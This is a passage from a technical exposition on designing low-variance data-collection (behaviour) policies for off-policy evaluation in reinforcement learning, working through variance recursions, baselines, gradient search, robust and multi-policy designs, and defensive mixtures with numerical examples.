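In a longer episode, an action also determines which states come next and how uncertain the later rewards are. Write $V_t(s)$ for the variance of the per-decision estimate from step $t$ onward, starting in state $s$. Write $\omega_t(s,a)$ for the variance of $v_{t+1}$ over the random next state, with $\sigma_R^2$ again for the reward noise. The law of total variance then gives

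$$V_t(s)=\mathbb{E}_{A\sim\mu_t}\Big[\rho_t^2\Big(q_t^2+\sigma_R^2+\omega_t+\mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(S_{t+1})\mid s,A\big]\Big)\Big]-v_t(s)^2 ,$$

where $q_t$, $\sigma_R^2$ and $\omega_t$ are evaluated at $(s,A)$. This is the recursion from Liu and colleagues behind the earlier breakdown of the on-policy variance, again with reward noise added.

The large bracket is the mean square of everything the estimate records after the action, before the current ratio multiplies it. The single-decision rule therefore applies, with this bracket in place of the mean squared reward. That gives a recursion, which starts at the last step, where $\omega$ and the later variance are zero:

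$$u_t(s,a)=q_t^2+\sigma_R^2+\omega_t+\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_{t+1}(S_{t+1})\mid s,a\big],$$

$$\mu^*_t(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_t(a\mid s)\sqrt{u_t(s,a)}}{B_t(s)},\qquad B_t(s)=\sum_a\pi_t(a\mid s)\sqrt{u_t(s,a)},\qquad V^*_t(s)=B_t(s)^2-v_t(s)^2 .$$

Later variance enters the formula for $V_t$ with a non-negative multiplier, $\rho_t^2$, so reducing it in any state helps, whatever the policy does earlier. This is why working backwards finds the best policy for the whole episode. If the evaluation discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, as in Goodall and colleagues' version, the later variance is also multiplied by γ².

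### The globally optimal and the one-step optimal policy

The policy μ\* is *globally optimal*, because each step takes into account that the later steps will also follow μ\*. Liu and colleagues recommend a simpler, *one-step optimal* policy $\hat\mu$. At each step it makes the best choice on the assumption that π takes all the later actions:

$$\hat\mu_t(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_t(a\mid s)\sqrt{m_t(s,a)},\qquad m_t(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(R_{t+1}+\dots+R_T)^2\mid S_t=s,A_t=a\big].$$

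$m_t$ is the mean square of the total remaining reward under π, and the rule treats that total as a single noisy reward. Each choice assumes that later actions follow π, but the collection policy uses $\hat\mu$ at every step, so the assumption is false except at the last step.

A two-step example shows this drawback. π first chooses between L and R with equal probability. L gives a reward of 5 and ends the episode. R gives no reward and leads to a second choice, where π chooses with equal probability between an action with reward 0 and one with reward 10. The value of π is 5, and the return from one episode under π has a variance of 12.5.

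At the second choice, both designed policies always take the action with reward 10. Its ratio is 0.5, so the weighted reward is 5. The first-choice probabilities of the globally optimal policy, μ\*, depend on this value. Because the estimate is 5 after either L or R, μ\* chooses them with equal probability, and every episode gives an estimate of 5.

The one-step policy is computed as if the second choice would still give a reward of 0 or 10 at random. The mean square is 25 after L and 50 after R, so $\hat\mu$ takes R with probability 0.586. An episode then gives 6.04 through L and 4.27 through R, for a variance of about 0.76. That is still a reduction of 94%, but all of it comes from the second choice. Leaving the first choice as it was under π would have given a lower variance.

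The two policies coincide if the collection policy cannot remove the later variance. Suppose a coin toss in the environment, not a second choice, decides whether R pays 0 or 10. The optimal probability for R is then 0.586, and the best variance is 11.43, only slightly lower than the 12.5 from running π. The one-step policy therefore falls furthest short of the optimal policy where π randomises a lot at later steps, which is also where a designed policy can reduce variance most.

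Liu and colleagues prefer the one-step version because, they argue, computing $u_t$ requires a model of the plant's transitions. They show that $m_t$ satisfies a recursion of the same form as an ordinary action value with a modified reward. If $r$ is the mean reward for the action, and with the noise term added, it reads

$$m_t = 2r\,q_t-r^2+\sigma_R^2+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{a'}\pi_{t+1}(a'\mid S_{t+1})\,m_{t+1}(S_{t+1},a')\;\Big|\;s,a\Big].$$

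Standard methods for estimating action values from logs can then estimate $m_t$ too. But the same algebra works for the globally optimal policy:

$$u_t = 2r\,q_t-r^2+\sigma_R^2+\mathbb{E}\big[B_{t+1}(S_{t+1})^2\mid s,a\big].$$

This is also an average over next states, so a regression on logged steps can estimate it without a transition model. The need for a model therefore seems a weak reason to give up global optimality. Estimation error is a better reason, because $B^2$ is a concave function of the values of $u$, so noise in the estimated $u$ tends to make the estimated later variance too low. The one-step recursion is linear and doesn't have this problem.

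### How much variance each policy removes

The revised paper by Liu and colleagues gives exact formulas for the improvement over running π. Let $V^\pi$, $V^*$ and $\hat V$ be the variances under π, μ\* and $\hat\mu$. For the globally optimal policy,

$$V^\pi_t(s)-V^*_t(s)=\mathrm{Var}_{A\sim\pi_t}\!\big(\sqrt{u_t(s,A)}\big)+\mathbb{E}_{A\sim\pi_t}\big[V^\pi_{t+1}(S_{t+1})-V^*_{t+1}(S_{t+1})\big],$$

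and for the one-step policy,

$$V^\pi_t(s)-\hat V_t(s)=\mathrm{Var}_{A\sim\pi_t}\!\big(\sqrt{m_t(s,A)}\big)+\mathbb{E}_{A\sim\hat\mu_t}\big[\rho_t^2\,\big(V^\pi_{t+1}(S_{t+1})-\hat V_{t+1}(S_{t+1})\big)\big].$$

In both formulas, the first term is the gain from the current step, and the second carries back the gains from later steps. In the two-step example, the globally optimal policy gains nothing at the first choice and 12.5 from the second. The one-step policy gains 1.07 at the first and 10.67 from the second, for a total of 11.74, which is 0.76 less than the globally optimal policy. Liu and colleagues gave the one-step expression only as a lower bound in the 2024 conference version, but the revised paper shows that it is an equality.

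Neither policy can do worse than π if its inputs are exact, since no term in the formulas is negative. The gain is zero only if, in every state the episode can reach, all the actions π might take have the same $u_t$ (or $m_t$). Liu and colleagues conjecture that this is rare in practice. Exact equality is probably rare, but the values could often be nearly equal, which would make the gain small. Suppose two settings of a cooling plant use 100 and 102 units of energy, π splits evenly between them, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10 for both. Running π gives a variance of 101, and the best behaviour policy gives 100.01. The choice of action accounts for only 1 of the 101, and the rest is noise that the behaviour policy can't reduce.

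### How the estimator changes the best policy

All of these formulas assume the unweighted estimator. For a single decision, the doubly robust estimate is $\hat v+\rho\,(R-\hat q(A))$. If the predictions are exact, only the noise remains, and the variance is

$$\sum_a\frac{\pi(a)^2\sigma^2(a)}{\mu(a)} .$$

In the three-action example, this variance is 1 when π collects the data, well below the 2.54 of the best behaviour policy without a baseline, and π takes no extra high-value actions. Estimating the value to within ±0.5 takes about 15 episodes, compared with 39 and 314 without a baseline. The new expression is minimised by $\mu\propto\pi\sigma$, which is π itself here because the noise is the same for all three actions. Using the earlier μ\* with the exact baseline raises the variance from 1 to 2.26.

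The weighted estimator has a different best policy because, in large samples, its variance depends on how far each reward lies from $J(\pi)$ rather than from zero. That policy is $\mu(a)\propto\pi(a)\sqrt{(q(a)-J(\pi))^2+\sigma^2(a)}$. In the three-action example, it has a variance of 19.70, only slightly below the 20.44 from running π. Using the weighted estimator with the μ\* designed for the unweighted one gives a variance of 34.68.

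| Behaviour policy | Unweighted | Weighted (large samples) | Doubly robust, exact predictions | Doubly robust, predictions 1, 7.5, 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π: 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 20.44 | 20.44 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| Even split | 5.24 | 22.32 | 1.32 | 1.82 |
| μ\*: 0.174, 0.413, 0.413 | 2.54 | 34.68 | 2.26 | 2.47 |

The last column shows that the baseline's advantage depends on good predictions. If the predictions for the two high-value actions are 7.5 instead of 10, running π with the baseline has a variance of 2.50, about the same as the designed policy without one. The designed policy is less sensitive to such errors. Computing μ\* from values of 1, 7.5 and 7.5 only raises its variance from 2.54 to 2.82. When the predictions might be poor, an even split with a baseline looks like a sensible compromise in this example, since its variance stays below 2 in both doubly robust columns.

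### Choosing the baseline and the policy together

Liu, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Doubly Optimal Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, treat the baseline and the behaviour policy as one optimisation problem. For any baseline $b_t(s,a)$, they prove that the best behaviour policy has the same form as before, with $(q_t-b_t)^2$ in place of $q_t^2$:

$$\mu_t(a\mid s)\propto\pi_t(a\mid s)\sqrt{u^b_t(s,a)},\qquad u^b_t=(q_t-b_t)^2+\sigma_R^2+\omega_t+\mathbb{E}\big[V^b_{t+1}(S_{t+1})\mid s,a\big].$$

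This formula again adds the noise term $\sigma_R^2$ to theirs. They then prove that the best baseline is the action value, $b_t=q_t$, which removes the first term. The best policy then no longer depends directly on the size of the rewards, and it takes an action more often when its outcome is hard to predict.

The result for an arbitrary baseline has limited practical use. Adjusting the policy for errors in the baseline requires knowing $q_t-b_t$, and a designer who knew that would correct the baseline instead. In practice, the designer treats the baseline as exact and adjusts the policy only for the remaining noise.

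The joint design can still reduce variance substantially when noise differs between actions. Suppose the cooling plant's settings still use 100 and 102 units of energy, but their noise standard deviations are now 2 and 14. Without a baseline, running π has a variance of 101 and the best behaviour policy has 98.8, because the large constant energy use outweighs the difference in noise. With an exact baseline, which removes that constant, running π has a variance of 100, and a policy that chooses the noisier setting 87.5% of the time reduces it to 64.

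Liu and colleagues also calculate how much the designed policy reduces variance compared with running a doubly robust estimator under π. At each step the reduction is $\mathrm{Var}_{A\sim\pi_t}(\sqrt{u_t})$, with $u_t$ computed for the exact baseline, plus the reductions carried back from later steps. If all actions are equally unpredictable, as in the three-action example, the designed policy does not reduce variance.

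In simulation tests, the method learned both the policy and the baseline from logged data. The table gives the variance relative to on-policy evaluation in two grid worlds with random rewards, averaged over 30 target policies.

| Method | 1,000 states | 27,000 states |
|---|---|---|
| Designed policy, no baseline | 0.467 | 0.481 |
| Running π with a baseline | 0.450 | 0.541 |
| Joint design | 0.274 | 0.283 |

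They also ran five robot tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo and counted the episodes needed to match the accuracy of 1,000 on-policy episodes. The joint design needed 225 to 492, the designed policy alone 356 to 810, and the baseline alone 439 to 658. The designed policy alone needed fewer episodes than the baseline alone in two tasks and more in the other three. These counts exclude the logs that all three methods learned from. Adding the designed policy to the baseline cut the number of episodes by 23% to 49%, so differences in unpredictability between actions were large enough to matter in these tasks, though whether that holds in a real plant depends on its noise.

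### Allocating by noise when each mean is estimated separately

Another kind of estimator has no ratios at all. It averages the observed rewards for each action and combines the averages using π's probabilities. Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak (2022), in *ReVar*, study data collection for this regression-type estimator. With $n$ samples in all, of which action $a$ gets a share $f(a)$, the variance is

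$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_a\frac{\pi(a)^2\sigma^2(a)}{f(a)},$$

and the best shares are $f\propto\pi\sigma$. This matches the doubly robust estimator with exact predictions, because the separate averages do the work of a baseline.

For longer episodes, Mukherjee and colleagues solve the problem when the possible states form a tree, so that only one path leads to each state. They assume known transition probabilities and get

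$$f(a\mid s)\propto\pi(a\mid s)\sqrt{\sigma^2(s,a)+\gamma^2\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,B(s')^2},$$

where $B(s')$ is the sum that normalises the shares in the next state. Apart from the discount factor, this is the joint-design recursion without $\omega_t$. That term disappears because the estimator averages over next states with the true probabilities and so doesn't depend on which ones happened to come up.

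One of their examples shows why the later states matter. Two first actions are equally likely under π, and their immediate rewards have noise variances of 400 and 600. Based on these rewards alone, the second action should get 55% of the samples. But later rewards have a noise variance of 400 after the first action and only 4 after the second, so the first action should get about 54%.

If several paths lead to the same state, the calculation becomes circular. The precision of a state's average depends on how many samples reach it along all the paths combined, which depends on the shares the calculation is supposed to find. The per-decision estimator avoids this because it scores each episode separately instead of pooling visits to a state. Mukherjee and colleagues use the tree formula anyway, and in a small grid world with many paths to each state, it gave a lower error than running π.

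Their algorithm, ReVar, estimates the noise as data come in and always takes the action furthest behind its intended share, instead of drawing actions at random. This removes the variance from random draws, but it leaves no usable action probabilities in the log, so nobody can apply importance sampling to the data later. In a test on a tree with 15 states, π took a nearly noiseless action 95% of the time and one with a variance of 20 the other 5%. ReVar's error eventually matched that of the ideal allocation. For a single state of that tree, the formula gives a variance for the ideal allocation that is about a tenth of the variance under π's own proportions.

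Noise-based allocation also applies to comparisons between two fixed policies. Li, Shi and colleagues (2023) consider a company that tests a new policy against its current one over many days, in *Optimal Treatment Allocation for Efficient Policy Evaluation in Sequential Decision Making*. They prove that if rewards can depend on the whole history of the day, the best design picks one policy in the morning and keeps it all day. It picks each policy with probability proportional to the standard deviation of that policy's total reward, given the conditions that morning. A day that switches between the policies could not have happened under either of them, so it gets zero weight in both estimates. If the current state is enough to predict what comes next, data from mixed days can be useful, and keeping one policy all day is not always optimal.

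This kind of allocation reduces variance only modestly. If the standard deviations are 3 and 1, splitting the days 75 to 25 reduces the variance of the estimated difference by 20% compared with an even split, and the reduction can't exceed 50% for any pair of standard deviations. Li and colleagues' design also has to estimate the standard deviations during the experiment. In one of their simulations where the two policies were equally noisy, an even split did better.

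## Learning the collection policy from trial runs, logs or a simulator

The formulas for the best behaviour policy need action values, which a designer has to estimate from episodes collected during the evaluation, from old logs, or from a simulator. If the behaviour policy can take every action that π can, errors in these values reduce only the precision of a reweighted estimate. The main questions are how much data each method needs before it beats running π, and how badly it performs when its inputs are wrong.

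### Gradient search during the evaluation

Hanna, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation Through Behavior Policy Search*, start by running π and adjust the policy as episodes come in. Their behaviour policy $\mu_\theta$ has the same form as π, for instance a neural network with the same layers, and θ is its list of parameters. They use the whole-trajectory estimator $G^{\text{IS}}$. Its mean doesn't depend on θ, so lowering the variance means lowering the mean square. Write $g(h)$ for the total reward of an episode $h$, $w_\pi(h)$ and $w_\theta(h)$ for the products of the two policies' action probabilities, and $p(h)$ for the plant's part of the episode's probability. Then

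$$\mathbb{E}\big[(G^{\text{IS}})^2\big]=\sum_h p(h)\,\frac{g(h)^2\,w_\pi(h)^2}{w_\theta(h)} .$$

Only the denominator depends on θ. The derivative of $1/w_\theta$ is $-\nabla\log w_\theta/w_\theta$, and rewriting the sum as an expectation gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathrm{Var}(G^{\text{IS}})=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\theta}\Big[(G^{\text{IS}})^2\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\mu_\theta(A_t\mid S_t)\Big].$$

The log of an episode contains every quantity on the right-hand side, so the search needs no model of the plant. The algorithm, *behaviour policy gradient*, runs a batch of episodes, averages the bracket over them, moves θ by a step size η times that average, and repeats. Each update makes the actions in an episode more likely in proportion to the square of that episode's weighted reward. The trial episodes also count towards the final estimate, since the weighted reward from each is an unbiased estimate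 under the policy that produced it.

Too large a step size can raise the variance instead of lowering it. In the two-action example, π takes $a_1$ (reward 1) 90% of the time and $a_2$ (reward 10) otherwise. Suppose we update θ, the log-odds of $a_2$, after every episode, and the first episode takes $a_2$. The squared weighted reward is 100 and the gradient of the log-probability is 0.9, so θ rises by 90η. With η = 0.01, the probability of $a_2$ rises from 10% to 21% and the variance falls from 7.29 to 2.08. With η = 0.1, the probability rises to 99.9% and the variance rises to about 728.

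The search then has trouble recovering. Almost every episode takes $a_2$ and barely changes θ. About one in 900 takes $a_1$, which gives a weighted reward of 811 and lowers the log-odds by roughly 66,000. After one such episode, μ practically never takes $a_2$, and every new estimate is 0.9 instead of 1.9.

Hanna and colleagues' search diverged at high step sizes in a grid world, though it worked at a range of lower ones. They say that in theory the method can't do worse than running π, but this holds only if every policy the search produces has a variance no higher than π's, and the algorithm doesn't enforce that condition.

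With suitably shrinking steps, the search converges to a local minimum of the variance. This is also the global minimum for some policies, such as those whose log-odds are linear in θ. For these policies, minus the log-probability of an action is convex in θ, so $1/w_\theta$ is convex too. The mean square is a sum of such terms with non-negative weights, so it is also convex. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation*, credit this result to a 2024 journal extension of the original paper. Neural networks have no such guarantee, and the chosen family may not contain the best policy overall.

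Hanna and colleagues tested the method on a 4 × 4 grid world with two target policies, one half-trained and one fully trained. After each search, they ran the final behaviour policy for 100 more episodes. The mean squared error was lower than with 100 episodes of π, by 85% for the half-trained policy and by 31% for the fully trained one, whose total rewards varied much less to begin with.

These figures describe the final policy and exclude the noisier episodes used to find it. The variance of a plain average depends on the average variance of its episodes, so if half the episodes have π's variance and half have 15% of it, the estimate from the whole run has 57.5% of the variance it would have had under π alone. Over the whole run, the gain for the trained policy was marginal. With neural-network policies, the search clearly beat running π on a task that involved swinging up a pole on a cart,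 but only slightly on one that involved swinging up a two-link arm.

They also combined the search with a doubly robust baseline in a 10 × 10 grid with random transitions. When they fitted the baseline on the first ten iterations and then froze it, the final policy's error was 57% lower than the error from running π with the same baseline. When they kept refitting the baseline, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Both kinds of baseline made the step size harder to set.

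In another test, one action ended the episode with a reward of 50. The search removed a larger share of the variance when π took that action more rarely. But a search that starts from π has no data on a rare action until that action is first taken.

### Matching the target proportions without weights

*Robust On-Policy Sampling for Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposes choosing actions so that the data match π's action proportions more closely than random sampling from π would. In its example, two actions have rewards of 2 and 4, π chooses each with equal probability, and the first three episodes have given rewards of 2, 2 and 4. Sampling the fourth action from π gives an expected average reward of 2.75, while choosing the action with reward 4 makes the average exactly 3, the true value of π.

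In larger problems, the method keeps a running average of $\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)$ over the actions taken, evaluated at π's parameters. If the data matched π's action proportions in every state, this average would be zero. Otherwise it points towards actions that the data contain too often. Before each action, the algorithm shifts π's parameters a step in the opposite direction and draws from the shifted policy. The method doesn't count visits to states, so it also works when states are continuous, but it needs a differentiable π with known parameters. It can also start from old data and collect new episodes with more of the actions that the old data contain too rarely.

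The final estimate is a plain average with no importance ratios. Zhong and colleagues correctly point out that an on-policy average is also biased once the earlier data are held fixed, unless those data already average to the true value. The earlier proofs, however, concern the average over all the data sets π could produce. The on-policy estimate is unbiased in that sense, but an estimate from steered data generally is not.

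The bias can be small. In the two-action example, two episodes with a step size of 1 give an expected estimate of 1.912 instead of 1.9. The mean squared error is 3.45, against 3.65 for two episodes of π. Reweighting the same two episodes by their actual probabilities removes the bias but raises the error to 3.78, which is higher than π's. The method is more precise without reweighting because the second episode tends to offset the error of the first. Reweighted episodes are uncorrelated, so their errors don't offset each other in this way. Liu and colleagues count robust on-policy sampling among the unbiased methods, which seems to be a mistake.

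At best, matching removes the variance due to the random choice of action. In the three-action example (target probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, mean rewards of 1, 10 and 10, noise variance 1), that would lower the variance from 20.44 to 1, the same as a perfect baseline. Both methods take the high-value actions as often as π does. The full reduction requires many visits to the same state, though. In a plant described by 50 sensor readings, hardly any state recurs, so matching can only roughly balance the actions across similar states. Zhong and colleagues report lower errors than running π in both finite and continuous problems, but later tests by other researchers found much smaller gains or none.

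### Designing the policy from logs

Liu and colleagues learn the one-step optimal policy from logs before the evaluation starts. The logs can consist of single steps, each with its time, state, action, reward and next state, and the policies that produced them can be unknown.

The method relies on *fitted Q-evaluation*, which learns π's action values by repeated regression. At the last step, it fits a function that predicts the reward from the state and action. It then moves back one step at a time, and each logged step gets the regression target

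$$r+\sum_{a'}\pi_{t+1}(a'\mid s')\,q_{t+1}(s',a').$$

A second pass with $2rq_t-r^2$ in place of the reward gives $m_t$, the mean square of the remaining total reward, which determines the action probabilities of the collection policy μ. The function fitted to $m_t$ outputs only positive numbers, so μ keeps full coverage however inaccurate the regression is.

The modified reward assumes that the state and action determine the reward. With noisy rewards, putting the logged reward $R$ into $2Rq_t-R^2$ subtracts the noise variance when it should be added. In the three-action example, the correct values of $m$ are 2, 101 and 101, but this formula averages 0, 99 and 99. The design would then almost never take the first action, which contributes 0.6 of the total value of 4.6, and the variance would be enormous. Expanding the square of the remaining reward gives a target that avoids the problem:

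$$R^2+2R\,v_{t+1}(s')+\sum_{a'}\pi_{t+1}(a'\mid s')\,m_{t+1}(s',a').$$

Liu and colleagues also work out how much errors in $m_t$ matter. Suppose the learned value is within a fraction κ of the true one for every action π might take. Then the variance reduction at each state shrinks by at most

$$\lambda(\kappa)\Big(\sum_a\pi_t(a\mid s)\sqrt{m_t(s,a)}\Big)^2,\qquad \lambda(\kappa)=\tfrac12\Big(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}}-1\Big)\approx\tfrac{\kappa^2}{4}.$$

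The loss grows with the square of κ, so small errors add little to it. In the three-action example, the variance is guaranteed to stay below 4.4 even when the values are off by up to 50%, compared with 2.54 for the exact design and 20.44 for π.

The guarantee is much weaker when all the action values are large and similar. For the two equally noisy cooling settings that use 100 and 102 units of energy, the best design lowers the variance only from 101 to 100.01, and errors of about 2% can cancel that reduction. If one value is 10% too low and the other 10% too high, the variance rises to 126. Subtracting a baseline of 101 from the rewards makes the design much less sensitive to such errors, and errors of 10% then add only about 0.25 to the variance.

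A further theorem gives the number of new episodes that suffices for an estimate within $h$ of the truth:

$$N\ge\Big[\frac{2(\sigma_\pi^2-\Gamma)}{h^2}+\frac{2b}{3h}\Big]\ln\frac{2}{p_{\text{on}}} .$$

Here $\sigma_\pi^2$ is the variance of running π, Γ is the guaranteed reduction, and $b$ bounds how far one episode's estimate can be from the true value. The probability of failure is at most $p_{\text{on}}$ plus the chance that the logs gave a worse $m_t$ than assumed.

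This is of little use for planning long runs, because $b$ grows exponentially with the horizon. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, each with a reward of at most 1 and a ratio of at most 1.1. Then $b$ is about 152,000, and for $h=1$ and $p_{\text{on}}=0.05$ the second term alone requires about 373,000 episodes. The theorem also assumes that $m_t$ is accurate, but there is no reason to expect this when the logs lack an action that π takes.

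The method did well when it had plenty of logs. Liu and colleagues tested it in a grid world with 27,000 states, using 30 target policies with 30 runs each. With 100,000 logged steps, the designed policy needed 540 new steps to match the accuracy of 1,200 steps collected with π. With 200,000 logged steps, it needed 420. Gradient search and robust on-policy sampling each needed 990.

The savings are worthwhile only if the logs already exist, since even the smaller log was more than 80 times as long as the on-policy evaluation it helped to shorten. The comparison also puts gradient search at a disadvantage. At 30 steps per episode, 1,200 steps make only 40 episodes, while Hanna and colleagues ran their search for 1,000 iterations in a far smaller grid. Liu and colleagues ran both rival methods with the settings from those methods' original papers because they saw no clear way to tune them on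 logs.

A more realistic test was an allocation problem in which 30 customers of ten types arrive one after another, and the policy gives each customer one of ten resources or turns them away. The target policies came from different stages of training, and the logs held 10,000 episodes generated during that training. With one unit of each resource, the variance was 0.513 times that of on-policy evaluation. With two units, it was 0.585 times. The two-unit version has about 17.7 million states, so the regression has to generalise to states absent from the logs.

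The table shows how many episodes each method needed to match 100 episodes of π on five simulated robots in MuJoCo.

| Task | Designed from logs | Gradient search | Robust on-policy sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 81 | 91 | 103 |
| Hopper | 54 | 89 | 100 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 72 | 103 | 99 |
| Inverted pendulum | 35 | 95 | 90 |
| Walker | 70 | 92 | 91 |

The logs for these tasks were unusually favourable because they contained 2,000 episodes of the target policy with at most 10% random actions mixed in. The designed policy also chose only one dimension of the robot's movement. Logs from an old controller that rarely takes the actions π would take might give a much smaller gain, and Liu and colleagues leave the use of unrelated logs in these tasks to future work.

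### Searching in a simulator that may be wrong

A simulator makes trial episodes cheap, so a gradient search can run there and leave the real plant for the final evaluation. If the simulator is wrong, though, the policy may suit the plant badly. Chen and colleagues therefore look for the policy with the lowest variance under the worst dynamics in a set that the user considers plausible:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_\omega\;\mathrm{Var}_{\mu_\theta,\,p_\omega}\big(G^{\text{IS}}\big),$$

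where ω stands for the parameters of the transition probabilities $p_\omega$.

In a variant of the two-action example, $a_2$ leads to a reward of 10 in the simulator, but in the plant it might lead to a reward of only 1, the same as $a_1$. The policy designed for the simulator takes $a_2$ 53% of the time. Its variance is zero if the simulator is right and 0.73 if it's wrong. Taking $a_2$ 38% of the time gives a variance of 0.33 in both cases, which is the lowest achievable worst-case variance.

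The algorithm has two loops. The inner loop holds the policy fixed and changes the dynamics by gradient ascent to make the variance as large as possible. With $G$ for the weighted reward and $\ell$ for the sum of $\log p_\omega(S_{t+1}\mid S_t,A_t)$ over the episode, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\omega\mathrm{Var}(G)=\mathbb{E}\big[G^2\nabla_\omega\ell\big]-2\,\mathbb{E}[G]\,\mathbb{E}\big[G\,\nabla_\omega\ell\big].$$

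The subtracted term is absent from the policy gradient and appears here because changing the dynamics also changes the value of π. The algorithm estimates the term's two factors from separate halves of the batch, which keeps the product unbiased. An optional penalty keeps the dynamics close to the simulator's, to avoid optimizing the policy for unrealistic dynamics. The outer loop then moves the policy one step along Hanna and colleagues' gradient under the dynamics just found, and the process repeats.

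When a simulator doesn't let users change its transition probabilities, Chen and colleagues reweight the simulated episodes by the ratio of new to old transition probabilities. Their inner loop then maximises the variance of the reweighted estimate inside the simulator, which differs from the variance an evaluation would have in a plant with the new dynamics. The loop can raise the reweighted estimate's variance just by making the transition ratios extreme.

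They prove that the double loop converges to the lowest worst-case variance for policies whose log-odds are linear in the parameters. After $n$ outer steps, the gap is at most $DL/\sqrt n$ plus the average error of the inner loop, where $D$ is the size of the parameter set. Here $L=\sqrt2\,B\,C^{2T}T^3$, where $T$ is the number of steps per episode, $C$ bounds each importance ratio and $B$ bounds the state features. With $T=10$, $C=1.5$ and $B=D=1$, $L$ is about 4.7 million, so $DL/\sqrt n$ falls to 1 only after about $2\times10^{13}$ outer steps.

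The proof also assumes that the inner loop gets close to the worst dynamics in the whole set. Chen and colleagues show only that the inner loop's gradient goes to zero, which can happen at a local maximum. The evidence for the method therefore comes mostly from experiments, which used neural networks and the last policy instead of the average that the theorem covers.

Chen and colleagues tested the methods on randomly generated decision problems with up to 30 states and 15 actions, and on an inventory problem. For each method, they searched for the dynamics that raised its variance the most and measured the increase over its variance in the original simulator. The robust policy had the smallest increase. Gradient search and robust on-policy sampling both had larger increases than running π, so tuning a policy to one set of dynamics can make its variance rise more than π's when the dynamics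 change.

A larger increase in variance doesn't necessarily lead to a higher final variance, since a tuned policy starts from a lower level. For robust on-policy sampling, whose policy keeps changing, the first test used the dynamics that would be worst if π collected the data, so that method wasn't tested on its own worst case. In a second test, all the methods were tested under the dynamics that are worst for running π, which put on-policy evaluation at a disadvantage. The robust policy had the lowest variance in that test.

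### One data set for several target policies

People often have several candidate policies to evaluate, and reweighting lets every episode count for all of them. For a single decision, the behaviour policy that minimises the sum of the variances is

$$\mu(a)\;\propto\;\sqrt{\sum_k\pi_k(a)^2\,m(a)},$$

where $k$ runs over the target policies and $m(a)$ is the mean squared reward. This follows from the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument as before.

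Sharing episodes helps if the candidate policies are similar. The table uses the target policy from the three-action example and a second target policy. It compares splitting the episodes evenly between them with using every episode to evaluate both, and lists the variance of each policy's estimate multiplied by the total number of episodes.

| Second target policy | Run each policy on half | Separate designs on half | Shared design on all |
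|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 40.9 and 42.5 | 5.1 and 5.2 | 3.0 and 2.9 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 40.9 and 27.9 | 5.1 and 4.1 | 7.7 and 5.7 |

When the two policies favor different actions, two separate designs do better than a shared one, even though each gets only half the episodes.

If only the difference between the two policies matters, the designer can reduce the variance further. The weight for the difference is $(\pi_1-\pi_2)/\mu$, and the best collection policy takes each action in proportion to $|\pi_1-\pi_2|\sqrt m$. For the similar pair, the variance of the estimated difference is 0.50 in the table's units, compared with 10.3 from two separate designs. This collection policy never takes the third action, because both candidates take it equally often. The data therefore give an unbiased estimate of the difference but not of either policy's value.

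Longer episodes complicate the design when there are several target policies. The backward recursion works for a single target policy because the best choice in a state doesn't depend on how the episode got there. With several, the earlier ratios differ between the policies, so the best proportions in a state may depend on the path to it. Two papers from 2025 study how to evaluate several policies: *Efficient Multi-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, by Liu, Chen and Zhang, and one by Russo and Pacchiano, who adapt the exploration as data arrive. Chen and colleagues note that Russo and Pacchiano assume fixed dynamics.

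### Defensive mixtures

Many of the failures above occur because the designed policy μ takes some important action far too rarely. The defensive mixture, which Hesterberg described in 1995, limits the damage by running the target policy π for the whole episode with probability α, and μ otherwise. Each episode's weight is the probability of its actions under π divided by their probability under the mixture. The mixture probability is at least α times the probability under π, so no weight can exceed 1/α.

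The analyst has to divide by the mixture's probability for every episode, whichever policy ran it. Dividing instead by the probabilities of the policy that ran the episode also gives an unbiased estimate if μ has coverage, but an episode run by μ can again have an enormous weight.

When the mixture chooses between π and μ afresh at every step, each single-step ratio is at most 1/α, so the weight after $T$ steps is only guaranteed to be at most $1/\alpha^T$. If μ almost never does what π does, a mixture that chooses once per episode follows π from start to finish with probability α, while one that chooses at every step has to pick π every time to do so, which happens with probability $\alpha^T$.

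Even when π and μ are similar, choosing between them once per episode can lower the average squared weight far more than mixing them at every step. If π splits evenly between two actions and μ splits 65 to 35, the average squared weight after 100 steps is about 12,500 when μ alone collects the data. Mixing in 10% of π at every step lowers it to about 1,900, while choosing π for the whole episode with probability α = 0.1 keeps it below 10.

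The mixture adds little variance when the design is good and can reduce it greatly when the design is bad. With α = 0.1, the variance of the best policy in the three-action example rises from 2.54 to 2.80. After the oversized gradient step in the two-action example, the mixture would have had a variance of 6.4 instead of 728, slightly lower than the variance from running π.

The mixture doesn't guarantee an improvement over π, though. For the three-action policy that takes each high-value action only 1% of the time, the mixture lowers the variance from 788 to 258, still far above π's 20.44. In general, the mean square of the whole-trajectory estimate under the mixture is at most 1/α times its value under π, and at most 1/(1−α) times its value under μ.

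The bound on the weights also makes sample-size formulas more useful. In the 100-step example with rewards of at most 1, each episode's estimate lies within 1,100 of the true value instead of 152,000, so the second term of Liu and colleagues' formula falls from 373,000 episodes to about 2,700.

An operator can also replace the random choice with a quota, running exactly 10% of the episodes under π and the rest under μ. With the same weights, the estimate is still unbiased, and its variance is never higher, because the number of episodes from each policy no longer varies by chance.

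## How a low-variance collection policy causes harm, and how to count it

The least-variance formula ignores the sign of an action's value, so an action that loses 100 gets as many samples as an equally likely one that gains 100. When the large losses come from damage, a policy designed only for precision causes that damage more often.

### A target policy that rarely crashes

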